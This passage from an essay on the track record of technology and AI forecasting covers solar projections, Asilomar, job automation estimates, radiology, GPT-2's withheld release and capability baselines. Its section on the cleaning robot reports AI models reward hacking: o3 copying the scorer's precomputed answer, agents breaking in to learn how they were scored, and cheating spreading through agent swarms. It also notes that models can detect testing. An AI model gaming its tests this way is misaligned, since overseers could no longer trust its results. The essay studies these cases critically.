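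| IEA, 2018 | New installations fall to 90 GW a year by 2035 | About 100 GW in 2018, over 400 GW in 2023 |
| Wood Mackenzie, 2019 | New installations peak at 120–125 GW a year through 2024 | About 135 GW in 2020, over 400 GW in 2023 |
| BloombergNEF, 2019 | 124–157 GW of new installations in 2021 | By 2021 the firm itself expected 160–209 GW |

The IEA's defence is that its scenarios are not forecasts. Its main scenario in those years showed where the policies that governments had adopted or announced would lead, so it wasn't wrong if governments then did more. This is a fair defence of a single scenario, but it is less convincing for a long series that missed in the same direction, since by then the agency could have expected policies to keep getting stronger and panels to keep getting cheaper.

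The projections that the agency does call forecasts were also too low, as PV Tech's *Is the IEA continuing to downplay global solar growth?* (2019) argued. Carbon Brief's *'Exceptional new normal'* (2021) reports that the IEA raised its forecast of wind and solar growth for 2021 by nearly 40% in one year, though partly because the pandemic did less damage than the agency had expected.

The table weakens the case that the IEA underestimated solar because it favours fossil fuels, as critics sometimes suspect. BloombergNEF and Wood Mackenzie also underestimated it, though they sell forecasts to investors and have good reason to get solar right. A journal study of every *Outlook* from 1993 to 2022, which pv magazine summarised, found the agency's projections of total energy demand largely accurate and those for solar far too low. Assuming that next year will resemble this year works for a quantity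 that changes slowly, such as total demand.

The solar projections are the clearest example of anchoring here. Each time, the agency's own previous report was evidence against its approach, and the agency still adjusted too little. However, a rule that scenarios may include only announced policies could have produced much the same projections, whatever the staff believed.

The harm from these projections is harder to establish. A government that trusted them would have built too few grid connections for solar and perhaps too many fossil fuel plants, but other things also influence those decisions. The agency has since changed its view considerably. Evans and Viisainen (2024) report in *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* that the agency's 2024 *Outlook* projected that solar generation would quadruple by 2030 and become the largest source of electricity by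 2033. That projection could prove too high if grids or storage fail to keep up.

### Asilomar and the recombinant DNA rules

*Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of debates about the new biology, describes a 1968 report to the National Academy of Sciences in which genetics experts predicted that human cloning was close and doubted that faulty genes could be replaced in the foreseeable future. Five years later, biologists could cut DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another. This technique, recombinant DNA, eventually made gene therapy possible. Nobody is known to have cloned a person.

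The worry in 1974 was about accidents. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and nobody knew. Berg and other leading scientists called for a pause on the riskiest experiments. Russo's *Reconsidering Asilomar* calls this response remarkably swift. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume.

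Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. They recommended physical barriers, such as sealed laboratories, and biological ones, meaning bacteria too weak to survive outside. They advised against a few experiments altogether. They also wrote that many of the hazards might turn out to be less serious or less likely than they suspected, and asked for regular reassessment.

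The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of laboratory containment, from ordinary good practice to the measures used for the deadliest germs. They applied to institutions that took NIH money, and private companies could follow them voluntarily.

Evidence soon began to favour relaxing the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research. By 1977 specialists in infectious disease had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was bad at colonising the gut and that scientists were very unlikely to turn it into an epidemic germ by accident. NIH researchers tested the risk by putting DNA from a mouse virus into the bacteria and giving them to mice, which almost never became infected with the virus. The NIH loosened its guidelines at the end of 1978 and again over the next few years,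 until most experiments needed only routine precautions.

The rules made some research harder. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to travel to a military laboratory in England for strict enough containment. Its rivals, working with the young company Genentech, built the gene chemically, which avoided the strictest rules, and produced human insulin first. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 call for a pause, became one of its sharpest critics and argued that the scientists had frightened the public for no good reason.

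Whether this was over-preparation depends on the date. In 1975 the scientists had almost no data about a possible harm that could spread and could not be reversed, so delaying some experiments by a year or two was reasonable. They acted while control was easy and knowledge scarce, which is one half of what writers on technology call the Collingridge dilemma. By the middle of 1977 the case for the strictest rules was much weaker, yet they stayed in force for about another 18 months, which looks more like over-preparation. The rules also delayed the mouse experiment that helped weaken the case for them, because it needed a maximum-containment laboratory.

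People often describe Asilomar as a precaution that worked, and that is true in a limited sense. It let research restart under conditions that most scientists and officials would accept, and that research supplied the evidence for relaxing the rules. If the later findings are right, though, the containment probably prevented few accidents, or none. The organisers also kept the agenda to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people, which a safe laboratory strain did not address.

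### How the cases compare

In three of the four cases, the assessors described the present well. The 1937 committee knew which inventions worked, ALPAC fairly measured the quality of the translations of its day, and the IEA knew how many solar panels had just been installed. The errors came from what they or their readers inferred about later years. In the fourth case, the Asilomar scientists acknowledged that they had no record of accidents to start from and had to plan for a danger they could only imagine.

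Better forecasting would have helped some of these assessors much more than others. The IEA could have found its error by comparing five old reports. The 1937 committee had no such check, because several of the inventions it missed were secret or depended on discoveries that nobody had made. ALPAC's forecast needed little correction, but its report might have done less damage if it had taken a wider view of who might want translations and stated more clearly how long its verdict should stand.

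The errors also differed in how long they took to undo. The NIH began relaxing its rules after two and a half years, partly because the scientists had asked for reassessment from the start. According to Hutchins, American machine translation took two decades to begin recovering. ALPAC's members had asked for continued research, but no one had to revisit their verdict on a set date. An AI plan that rests on a judgment that current systems can't do something will face the same problem.

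### How accurate technology forecasts usually are

These four cases are a poor basis for estimating how accurate forecasts are, because people remember them for being dramatic. Rutherford's "moonshine" remark appears in many lists of bad predictions, which leave out any physicist who correctly dismissed some other idea in 1933. Such lists make experts look too cautious, while a list of predictions about flying cars and cities on the Moon would make them look too bold. A commenter on the forum post *Futurism's Track Record* therefore recommends choosing past predictions systematically, because people otherwise end up studying those that were right or spectacularly wrong.

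*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Experts did little better than anyone else. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, so neither is a safe default. Predictions about the effects of a technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

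Computing may be easier to forecast than other fields. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those in computers and communication were correct. That is encouraging for people who plan for AI, but the evidence is one list by two authors, written when computer hardware was improving at an unusually steady rate.

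*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), a study by the consultancy Bryce for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, covered a wider range of subjects, including population and the economy. Mullins took as many long-term forecasts (at least ten years ahead) as possible from 16 documents and could check 435 of them. A forecast succeeded if the event happened close enough to the predicted date, usually within 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. Of the technology forecasts, 37% succeeded, compared with 41% for population and 18% for the economy.

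Forecasts that extended measured trends did best, at 48%, and those based on expert opinion did worse, at 16%. The second figure is less reliable than it looks, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation study. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) also found that quantitative methods did better. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, they tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon mattered, with shorter horizons giving better results.

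Mullins, by contrast, found no difference in accuracy between forecasts of ten years and those of more than twenty. The scoring may explain this, because a margin of 30% allows a ten-year forecast to miss by three years and a thirty-year forecast to miss by nine.

Across all the subjects Mullins studied, forecasters predicted events too early about as often as too late, so planners have no general reason to shift every AI forecast earlier or later. A forecaster's record on a specific subject is better evidence. By the mid-2010s, for example, the IEA's old reports were enough to tell whether its next solar projection was likely to be too high or too low.

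## Which expectations deep learning overturned, and which it did not fulfil

A forecaster's past record is less useful when the technology changes, as AI did around 2012. Until then, automating a task had usually meant working out its rules and writing them into a program. *Deep learning* instead trains a neural network, a program with many layers of adjustable numbers, on examples until it gives good answers. The idea was old, but Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto showed how well it worked with enough data and fast graphics chips. In 2012 they trained a network on 1.2 million photographs and entered it in ImageNet, an annual contest in recognising objects. The correct label was missing from its top five guesses for 15.3% of pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

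Similar networks soon became the standard method for speech recognition and translation, and in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Today's large language models developed from networks trained to predict the next word in huge amounts of text.

### The left turn

The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane wrote *The New Division of Labor* (2004) partly to correct people who had expected too much of computers. They begin with a 1964 memo in which a committee that included the chemist Linus Pauling warned President Johnson of mass unemployment. Forty years later, programmers still hadn't got computers to cross a crowded room and pick an apple from a bowl, as any four-year-old can. In 1964 it was easy to assume that computers would soon manage such things, because they could already play a good game of chess.

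According to the blog post *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles*, Levy and Murnane arranged tasks along a spectrum. It ran from tasks with known rules, such as arithmetic or approving a mortgage from a credit score, to tasks that depend on recognising patterns, with driving as their main example. They wrote that a driver turning left across traffic has so much to take into account that it is "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" behind the manoeuvre (quoted in Frey and Osborne, 2013, *The Future of Employment*).

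Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2014), in *The Second Machine Age*, called the book by far the best research on its subject when it came out. The year the book was published, the US military's research agency, DARPA, offered $1 million to the winner of a race for driverless vehicles, and the entrants barely managed a few miles, according to the Computer History Museum. But in October 2010 Google announced that it had converted several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Engineers had got round the need for a complete set of rules by using detailed maps, better sensors and software that learned from data.

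Turning those cars into a large business took much longer. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reached 500,000 paid rides a week in spring 2026, twice as many as a year earlier (InsideEVs, *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*). By September it was operating in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, though the cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Levy and Murnane's forecast therefore failed within six years as a claim about what engineers could build, but it held up much longer as career advice, because someone who started driving a taxi in 2004 could have worked for 15 years or more before facing a driverless competitor.

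Levy and Murnane made another assumption that mattered more for policy than their left-turn example. They expected the boundary between human and computer work to keep moving in the same direction, towards "expert thinking" and "complex communication", and they wanted schools to prepare people for such work. MIT News summed up their advice in 2005 as being "more human". Schools that followed it served their pupils well for nearly two decades. Then language models began to explain, persuade and solve unfamiliar problems, the skills Levy and Murnane had treated as safe.

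### How Frey and Osborne arrived at 47%

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, an economist and an engineer at Oxford, used the left turn as a warning about underestimating computers. They then estimated which American jobs computers could take over:

1. They started with O\*NET, a US government database of the tasks and abilities that each occupation involves, and matched it to employment figures for 702 occupations.
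2. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand. An occupation got a 1 if "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. Taxi drivers and paralegals got a 1, surgeons and lawyers a 0.
3. They chose nine O\*NET ratings for abilities that they thought machines lacked. Three concerned dexterity and cramped workspaces, two concerned creativity, and four concerned social skills such as persuasion and caring for others.
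4. They trained a statistical model on the 70 labelled occupations. It turns the nine ratings into a score *f* and the score into a probability, 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*f*</sup>). A score of 0 means a 50% chance that computers could do the job, and a score of 2 means 88%.
5. They applied the model to all 702 occupations and added up the jobs in those with a probability above 70%. These made up 47% of US employment.

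To check the model, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the labels and had it predict the other half. Given one occupation labelled automatable and another labelled not automatable, it ranked the first as more automatable about 89% of the time. But this shows only that the labels could be largely predicted from the nine ratings. If the researchers were wrong about what would be difficult to automate, the model carried their mistake into its estimates for occupations across the economy. Its estimates also contradicted some of their labels. For example, they had labelled waiters as not automatable, but the model gave waiters a 94% chance of automation.

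Frey and Osborne based the three "bottlenecks" directly on the technology of 2013. For dexterity, they relied on a robotics roadmap from that year and doubted that engineers would fully solve the problem within a decade or two. For social skills, they pointed to the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest in which chatbots had failed to pass as human, and attributed the failures to the difficulty of spelling out common sense. For creativity, they thought that computers could already produce novelty but that programmers couldn't state what people value clearly enough to encode it.

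The last two arguments have the same flaw as the argument about the left turn. They assume that somebody has to write down common sense or good taste before a machine can use it. Language models learned much of both from examples. Frey and Osborne had themselves explained how learning from data was overcoming this obstacle elsewhere, yet they gave writers a 3.8% chance of automation and mathematicians 4.7%. AI systems now write fluently and solve open problems in research mathematics. Dexterity has remained more of a bottleneck, especially in cluttered homes.

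### What happened to the jobs

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, asked a narrower question about single tasks. People and GPT-4 judged whether access to a language model would let a worker do each task in half the time or less, with no loss of quality. The paper called such tasks *exposed*, whether the model would help the worker or replace them. Allowing for some extra software built on the models, it estimated that about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half exposed.

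The two studies rank some occupations in nearly opposite order. The human raters in the 2023 study marked every task of mathematicians and writers as exposed, but no task of dishwashers, an occupation to which Frey and Osborne had given a 77% chance of automation. Frey and Osborne expected computers to replace mainly low-paid workers with little education, while Eloundou and colleagues found more exposure in better-paid jobs. Part of the difference is that Frey and Osborne included robots, while Eloundou and colleagues considered language models, which can't do physical work such as washing dishes.

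Eloundou and colleagues also started from the systems of their day, but they stated that assumption in their instructions to raters, who had to imagine a model that takes text, handles about 2,000 words of context and doesn't know recent facts unless the user supplies them. Anyone using the estimates in 2026 can see that none of these limits still applies and that the exposure figures are probably too low.

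Neither study predicted how many people would lose their jobs. Frey and Osborne left out wages, regulation and public resistance, and suggested a period of "perhaps a decade or two", so continued employment growth since 2013 doesn't refute them. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) raised a better objection in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*. They looked at the tasks that individual workers reported instead of treating everyone in an occupation alike, and found only about 9% of American jobs at high risk.

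The labour evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports each study in part:

- Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, while older workers in the same occupations had held steady or gained.
- Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of Danish workers to official records. They found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.
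- The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that American white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023 while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs, according to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). They attributed the gap to people whom employers never hired and named AI as a possible cause.
- Ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less since Waymo arrived, according to data from the company Gridwise that Tidmarsh (2026) describes in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*.

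The American office figures fit Eloundou and colleagues' estimates better than those of Frey and Osborne, who had given application developers a 4.2% chance of automation and put most professional jobs in the low-risk group. The Los Angeles figures fit Frey and Osborne's estimate of an 89% chance for taxi drivers. It is unclear how much AI is responsible for either result. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, so young programmers might have struggled anyway. A planner who had used the 2013 ranking to justify retraining drivers as programmers would have moved them towards jobs where entry-level hiring later weakened.

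### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the ImageNet winners, told an audience in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Those ten years have passed and radiologists are in demand. Mousa (2025), in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, reports that American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025 and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. This happened even though American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology. Mousa gives several reasons. Models that do well on test images often do worse in a new hospital, insurers and regulators are reluctant to let software work alone, and radiologists spend only about a third of their time reading images.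 Faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans.

Hinton was closer to the truth about reading the images. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet* on a randomised trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 Swedish women. In one group, AI scored each mammogram for risk, and usually one radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. In the other, two radiologists read every image without AI. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could have been chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that using AI cut the number of readings by 44%.

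The trial shows that a screening programme using AI can manage with much less reading by radiologists. It doesn't show that software can do the job alone, because it compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction (Lohr, *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*).

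Hospitals ignored Hinton's advice. If American programmes had stopped training radiologists for five years from 2016, the country would now have at least 5,000 fewer of them, in a profession of fewer than 40,000. The country would also have needed years to recover, because training takes about five years after medical school. Training too many is a smaller mistake, since programmes can cut places each year as evidence comes in. Hinton's forecast was too bold, but his advice would have been risky even with a better forecast. He also repeated the mistake of the 1964 committee, which saw computers master one difficult task and assumed that the rest of human work would follow.

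### Was withholding GPT-2 an over-reaction?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several plausible paragraphs. It withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and write spam. It published a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

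Critics thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger of GPT-2, perhaps for publicity, and making it harder for other researchers to check its work. GPT-2's text often contradicted itself or drifted off topic, and spammers already had cheap ways to write spam. Withholding the model also did little to stop anyone determined to build their own. In August 2019 two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a version they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

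In OpenAI's favour, the delay was short, did little harm and was easy to reverse. The company called it an experiment, admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right and promised to discuss it again in six months, whereas ALPAC set no date for revisiting its verdict on machine translation. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) describes studies that OpenAI and outside partners carried out during the delay on how convincing the text was, how well software could detect it and whether extremists could adapt the model. Readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the next size down, which was a good reason to release the full model.

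The lack of misuse doesn't settle whether OpenAI over-prepared, because the full model was unavailable for most of the nine months and the precaution itself may have prevented some misuse. A fairer test is what OpenAI could have known in February. It knew that the model wrote much better text than earlier models, but not how people would use it, so a few months of study was reasonable. The case that OpenAI over-prepared is stronger from August, when a close copy was public and further delay could protect very little.

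### The cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is a research plan that has lasted well, though its main example is an imaginary robot that cleans offices. The robot could go wrong in five ways. It might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, game the measure of its success, or behave badly when people can't check on it often enough. It might also try something dangerous while learning, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or fail in a new setting such as a factory.

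Gaming the measure, or *reward hacking*, is the problem that has carried over most clearly. Developers train many AI systems with rewards, adjusting them so that behaviour that scores well becomes more likely. If a cleaning robot is rewarded when it sees no mess, it can earn the reward by cleaning or by switching off its camera. If its designers measure cleaning by how much bleach it uses, it can pour bleach down the drain.

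Very little of this depends on the robot. The problem arises when designers can't measure what they want and reward something close to it, when training pushes the system hard towards that measure, and when the system can change the measure without doing the work. All three conditions can hold for a language model that writes software. If training rewards the model for passing a set of tests, it can fix the program or tamper with the tests. Amodei and colleagues also expected the problem to grow as systems became more complex, because complex systems would have more ways to cheat. The increase in capability that made the left turn obsolete therefore made their argument more relevant.

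METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, had documented models cheating on tests a year earlier in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one test, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program. It wrote one that found the correct answer already calculated by the scoring program and returned it. METR concluded that the agents' main motive in the July 2026 break-in seemed to be to learn how their evaluation was scored. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026), Vaid ran experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

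The 2016 plan dealt mostly with one system at a time, so it did not anticipate cheating that spreads through a team. It also left deliberate misuse, OpenAI's main worry about GPT-2, to others. A cleaning robot that switched off its camera might plausibly not know that its designers would object. But when METR asked o3 whether its cheating matched what the user intended, the model answered no all ten times. Explaining the goal more clearly is therefore unlikely to be enough.

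### Judging the future by today's tools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to write about AI risk, gave a general explanation of why experts miss what is coming. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, was answering researchers who said that AI as capable as people across the board was decades away and that safety work could wait. One part of his argument runs as follows:

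- Researchers judge how far away something is by how hard it would be with the tools they have.
- Those tools improve quickly. He suggested that one computer science graduate could do in a week anything that the whole field could barely do with neural networks about five years earlier.
- Companies pay leading researchers to work on things that are only just possible, so the work always feels hard, whether a breakthrough is two years away or fifty.

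If all three are true, the difficulty researchers feel is very weak evidence about timing, and planners who wait for experts to find the work easy will wait too long. Yudkowsky's title refers to a 1968 experiment in which students sat in a room that filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave, and Yudkowsky expected no event in AI to do the same.

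The forecasts about work support the first premise. Levy and Murnane imagined driving as a set of rules because programmers worked with rules, and Frey and Osborne's question about each job referred to "state of the art" equipment. Yudkowsky's evidence is thinner. He relies partly on popular articles by researchers and partly on a conference panel, where he asked the speakers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that puts away clean dishes without breaking them. The other said that no system would reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to.

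The speaker who gave that second answer judged the difficulty accurately for the two years Yudkowsky had asked about, but that judgment was almost useless a year later. GPT-2 scored about 71% in February 2019, roughly when the two years ran out, and *WinoGrande* reported about 90% later that year. This fits Yudkowsky's view that confident forecasts rarely work more than one or two years ahead.

GPT-2 also supports the second premise. In 2019, training it required a leading laboratory. In 2024, the programmer Andrej Karpathy trained an equivalent model in 24 hours for $672. Driving is a counterexample, because it took about 15 years to get from Google's first self-driving cars to a service that gives hundreds of thousands of rides a week. Mistakes in a paragraph do little harm, while a driverless car service has to handle rare situations, satisfy regulators and earn back the cost of its fleet.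 The premise seems to hold for reproducing a result on a computer, but much less for using it where errors hurt people.

Hinton fits the third premise poorly. Few people knew better how hard it was to make neural networks work, yet he thought radiologists would soon be obsolete. He too judged the future by the tools of his day, but he was thinking of their latest success rather than their daily frustrations. Planners who took a simple rule from Yudkowsky, that everything arrives sooner than experts think, would have agreed with Hinton and closed radiology training programmes.

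Yudkowsky's historical examples are famous bad predictions. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later he and his brother flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he produced one. The weakness of such examples is that they leave out the predictions that were right. As Yudkowsky concedes, people also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years. A reader replied that seeing no sign of a breakthrough is still weak evidence that none is near. That seems right, but most of Yudkowsky's argument still holds, because weak evidence can't justify confidence that something is decades away.

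He was more hopeful about statements that don't depend on a date. He wrote that people can sometimes say useful things about the consequences of a development without knowing when it will happen, and he cited *Concrete Problems* as proof that they could already do productive safety work. Amodei and colleagues could explain what would probably happen if developers rewarded a machine for passing tests it could tamper with, without having to predict when a machine would be able to do so.

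## Establishing what current systems can do, in tests and in practice

Amodei and colleagues could leave dates out of their argument, but most people who plan for AI risk can't. A health ministry deciding whether to pay for DNA screening this year has to say what AI systems can do now, and so does a company choosing safeguards for its next model. This capability baseline is hard to get right because a model's results depend on who tests it and how, and because the baseline starts to go out of date before anyone acts on it.

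### What a baseline should record

A baseline needs a date, and because trials are slow, it should be the date of the models rather than of the document.

An assessment of current capabilities should name the systems it covers, because the leader in one field may trail in another. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks used to score AI systems). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166 points, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra also set a record in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. A planner worried about AI-written malware would have started from the wrong model if they had checked only the overall index.

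A model may score low only because testers did little to draw out its best performance, a process evaluators call *elicitation*. Models do better when testers give them more time to reason, tools such as web search, or several attempts, so testers should report how much elicitation they did with any baseline. For *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks that need both biology and programming, the researchers ran each model at the highest reasoning effort its provider supported. Time limits also affect scores. OpenAI reports that on a test of using a computer, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. The gap would probably have been wider if a tester had stopped both models after 40 minutes.

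Extra effort in testing can't remove every source of error. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that models can often tell when someone is testing them, so tests might underestimate the harm the models would do in the real world.

Outsiders usually can't test a model before its developer releases it, but the model may be on sale by the time a plan takes effect. Developers' warnings are some of the best public evidence about unreleased models, and Bommasani and colleagues collected several. In February 2025, Anthropic wrote that there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards against weapons misuse, and in May it released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards. Google thought revisions to Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach the company's critical level for cyberattacks within a few months. A planner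 who read these warnings could have treated any baseline from early 2025 as a minimum.

A baseline should also separate test scores from results in practice. *LABBench2* (2026) rebuilt an older biology benchmark to be more realistic, for example by requiring models to write their own answers and find information in files. Every model's accuracy fell by between 26% and 46% compared with the old version, although the models were no less capable. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* similarly points out that many benchmarks use charts and images that scientists selected for their papers, while everyday laboratory work is full of failed experiments and ambiguous pictures.

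### How quickly the California baseline aged

The California report came from a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for advice on AI. Its June 2025 summary of AI's capabilities relied on an international scientific report by 96 experts, published that January. The summary said most experts agreed that models could not independently carry out long projects, "such as multi-day programming or research tasks". Models also couldn't use robots to do useful household work or reliably avoid false statements.

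This was probably a fair description when the international experts wrote it, but the part about programming was out of date within two years. By late 2026 AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. The newsletter Latent Space had early access to GPT-6 Astra and used more than 20 billion tokens (short chunks of text) trying it on practical work. It called Astra one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". In November, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recommended Claude Fable 5.2 specifically for long, difficult or very complex tasks. These are enthusiastic users' opinions rather than results from controlled tests, but recommending any model for such tasks would have been odd in early 2025.

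The 2025 sentence covered both programming and research, but the part about research has become outdated more slowly, so a planner reusing the sentence would now need to describe the two separately. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tests how well AI systems design their own experiments in simulations of real laboratories. The strongest model averaged less than 50 out of 100. Another leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, most often made the experimental error of accepting an explanation without running a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives.

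Bommasani and colleagues wrote elsewhere in the report that models had improved rapidly since September 2024, and that evidence on weapons risks had grown since their own draft three months earlier. But they listed the limits of AI in the present tense, without naming the models that had shown those limits. A more durable version might have read: "In January 2025, the best public models could not finish programming projects that take a person several days. Developers may have better models. This should be checked again by December." A reader in late 2026 would then see that the check was overdue.

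### Models doing office work

Judging a research plan is much harder than checking whether a program works, which is often easy. Epoch AI therefore gave models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give several reasons why models can do better on benchmarks than on this kind of work. Benchmark designers often want to compare new models with older ones rather than with people, and they tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models specifically to do well on benchmarks.

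In October 2026 the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the marks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) describes the results Epoch AI published three weeks later for newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. None of the six models tested met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

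Planners could underestimate or overestimate the models from these results. Although no model met the standard, one that earns 82% of the marks may save most of the labour if a person can quickly fix the rest. But if the missing 18% includes the main finding, the person may have to start again. The best score also rose by 17 points between the two rounds, so a plan that used the October figure was out of date within a month.

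The right standard also depends on the risk. Epoch AI asked whether it would accept the work from its own staff. That standard is sensible when planning for job losses, but it is too high for mass fraud, because a fraudster who sends a million messages doesn't need each one to be that good.

### The virology forecast

Biosecurity planners underestimated how soon a model would match experts on a difficult test, and then overestimated how much such models would help beginners in a laboratory.

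In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. They asked how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic, deliberately or by accident, that killed more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3% a year. It rose to 1.5% a year if a language model could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to troubleshoot laboratory experiments.

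The median respondent expected models to reach that level after 2030. Williams and colleagues then worked with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio to measure how teams of virologists did on the test. OpenAI's o3 matched the top team in April 2025, within months of the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Most respondents were off by at least five years about a capability that they could nearly have tested when they were surveyed.

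The mistake affects how a planner should read the 0.3%. For an event that kills 100,000 people, an annual risk of 0.3% means an average of 300 deaths a year, and 1.5% means 1,500. If one forecaster had given both figures, that forecaster can't have thought a model had more than a 20% chance of passing in time, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. The published figures are medians of many people's answers, so this is only a rough guide, but the low estimate seems to have depended heavily on forecasters expecting the capability to arrive late.

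o3's passing the test doesn't mean that the risk rose to 1.5%. Months after o3 passed, experts and forecasters were surveyed for the Active Site trial, and their median estimate for a similar event in 2028 was again 0.3%. The two surveys had different respondents and slightly different questions, but the later respondents seem to have found the result less alarming than the earlier ones had expected to. They may have been right, because answering a virologist's questions falls well short of getting a beginner through an experiment.

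The experts were more hopeful about precautions. In another scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. The median estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards hard to bypass and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

### The Active Site trial

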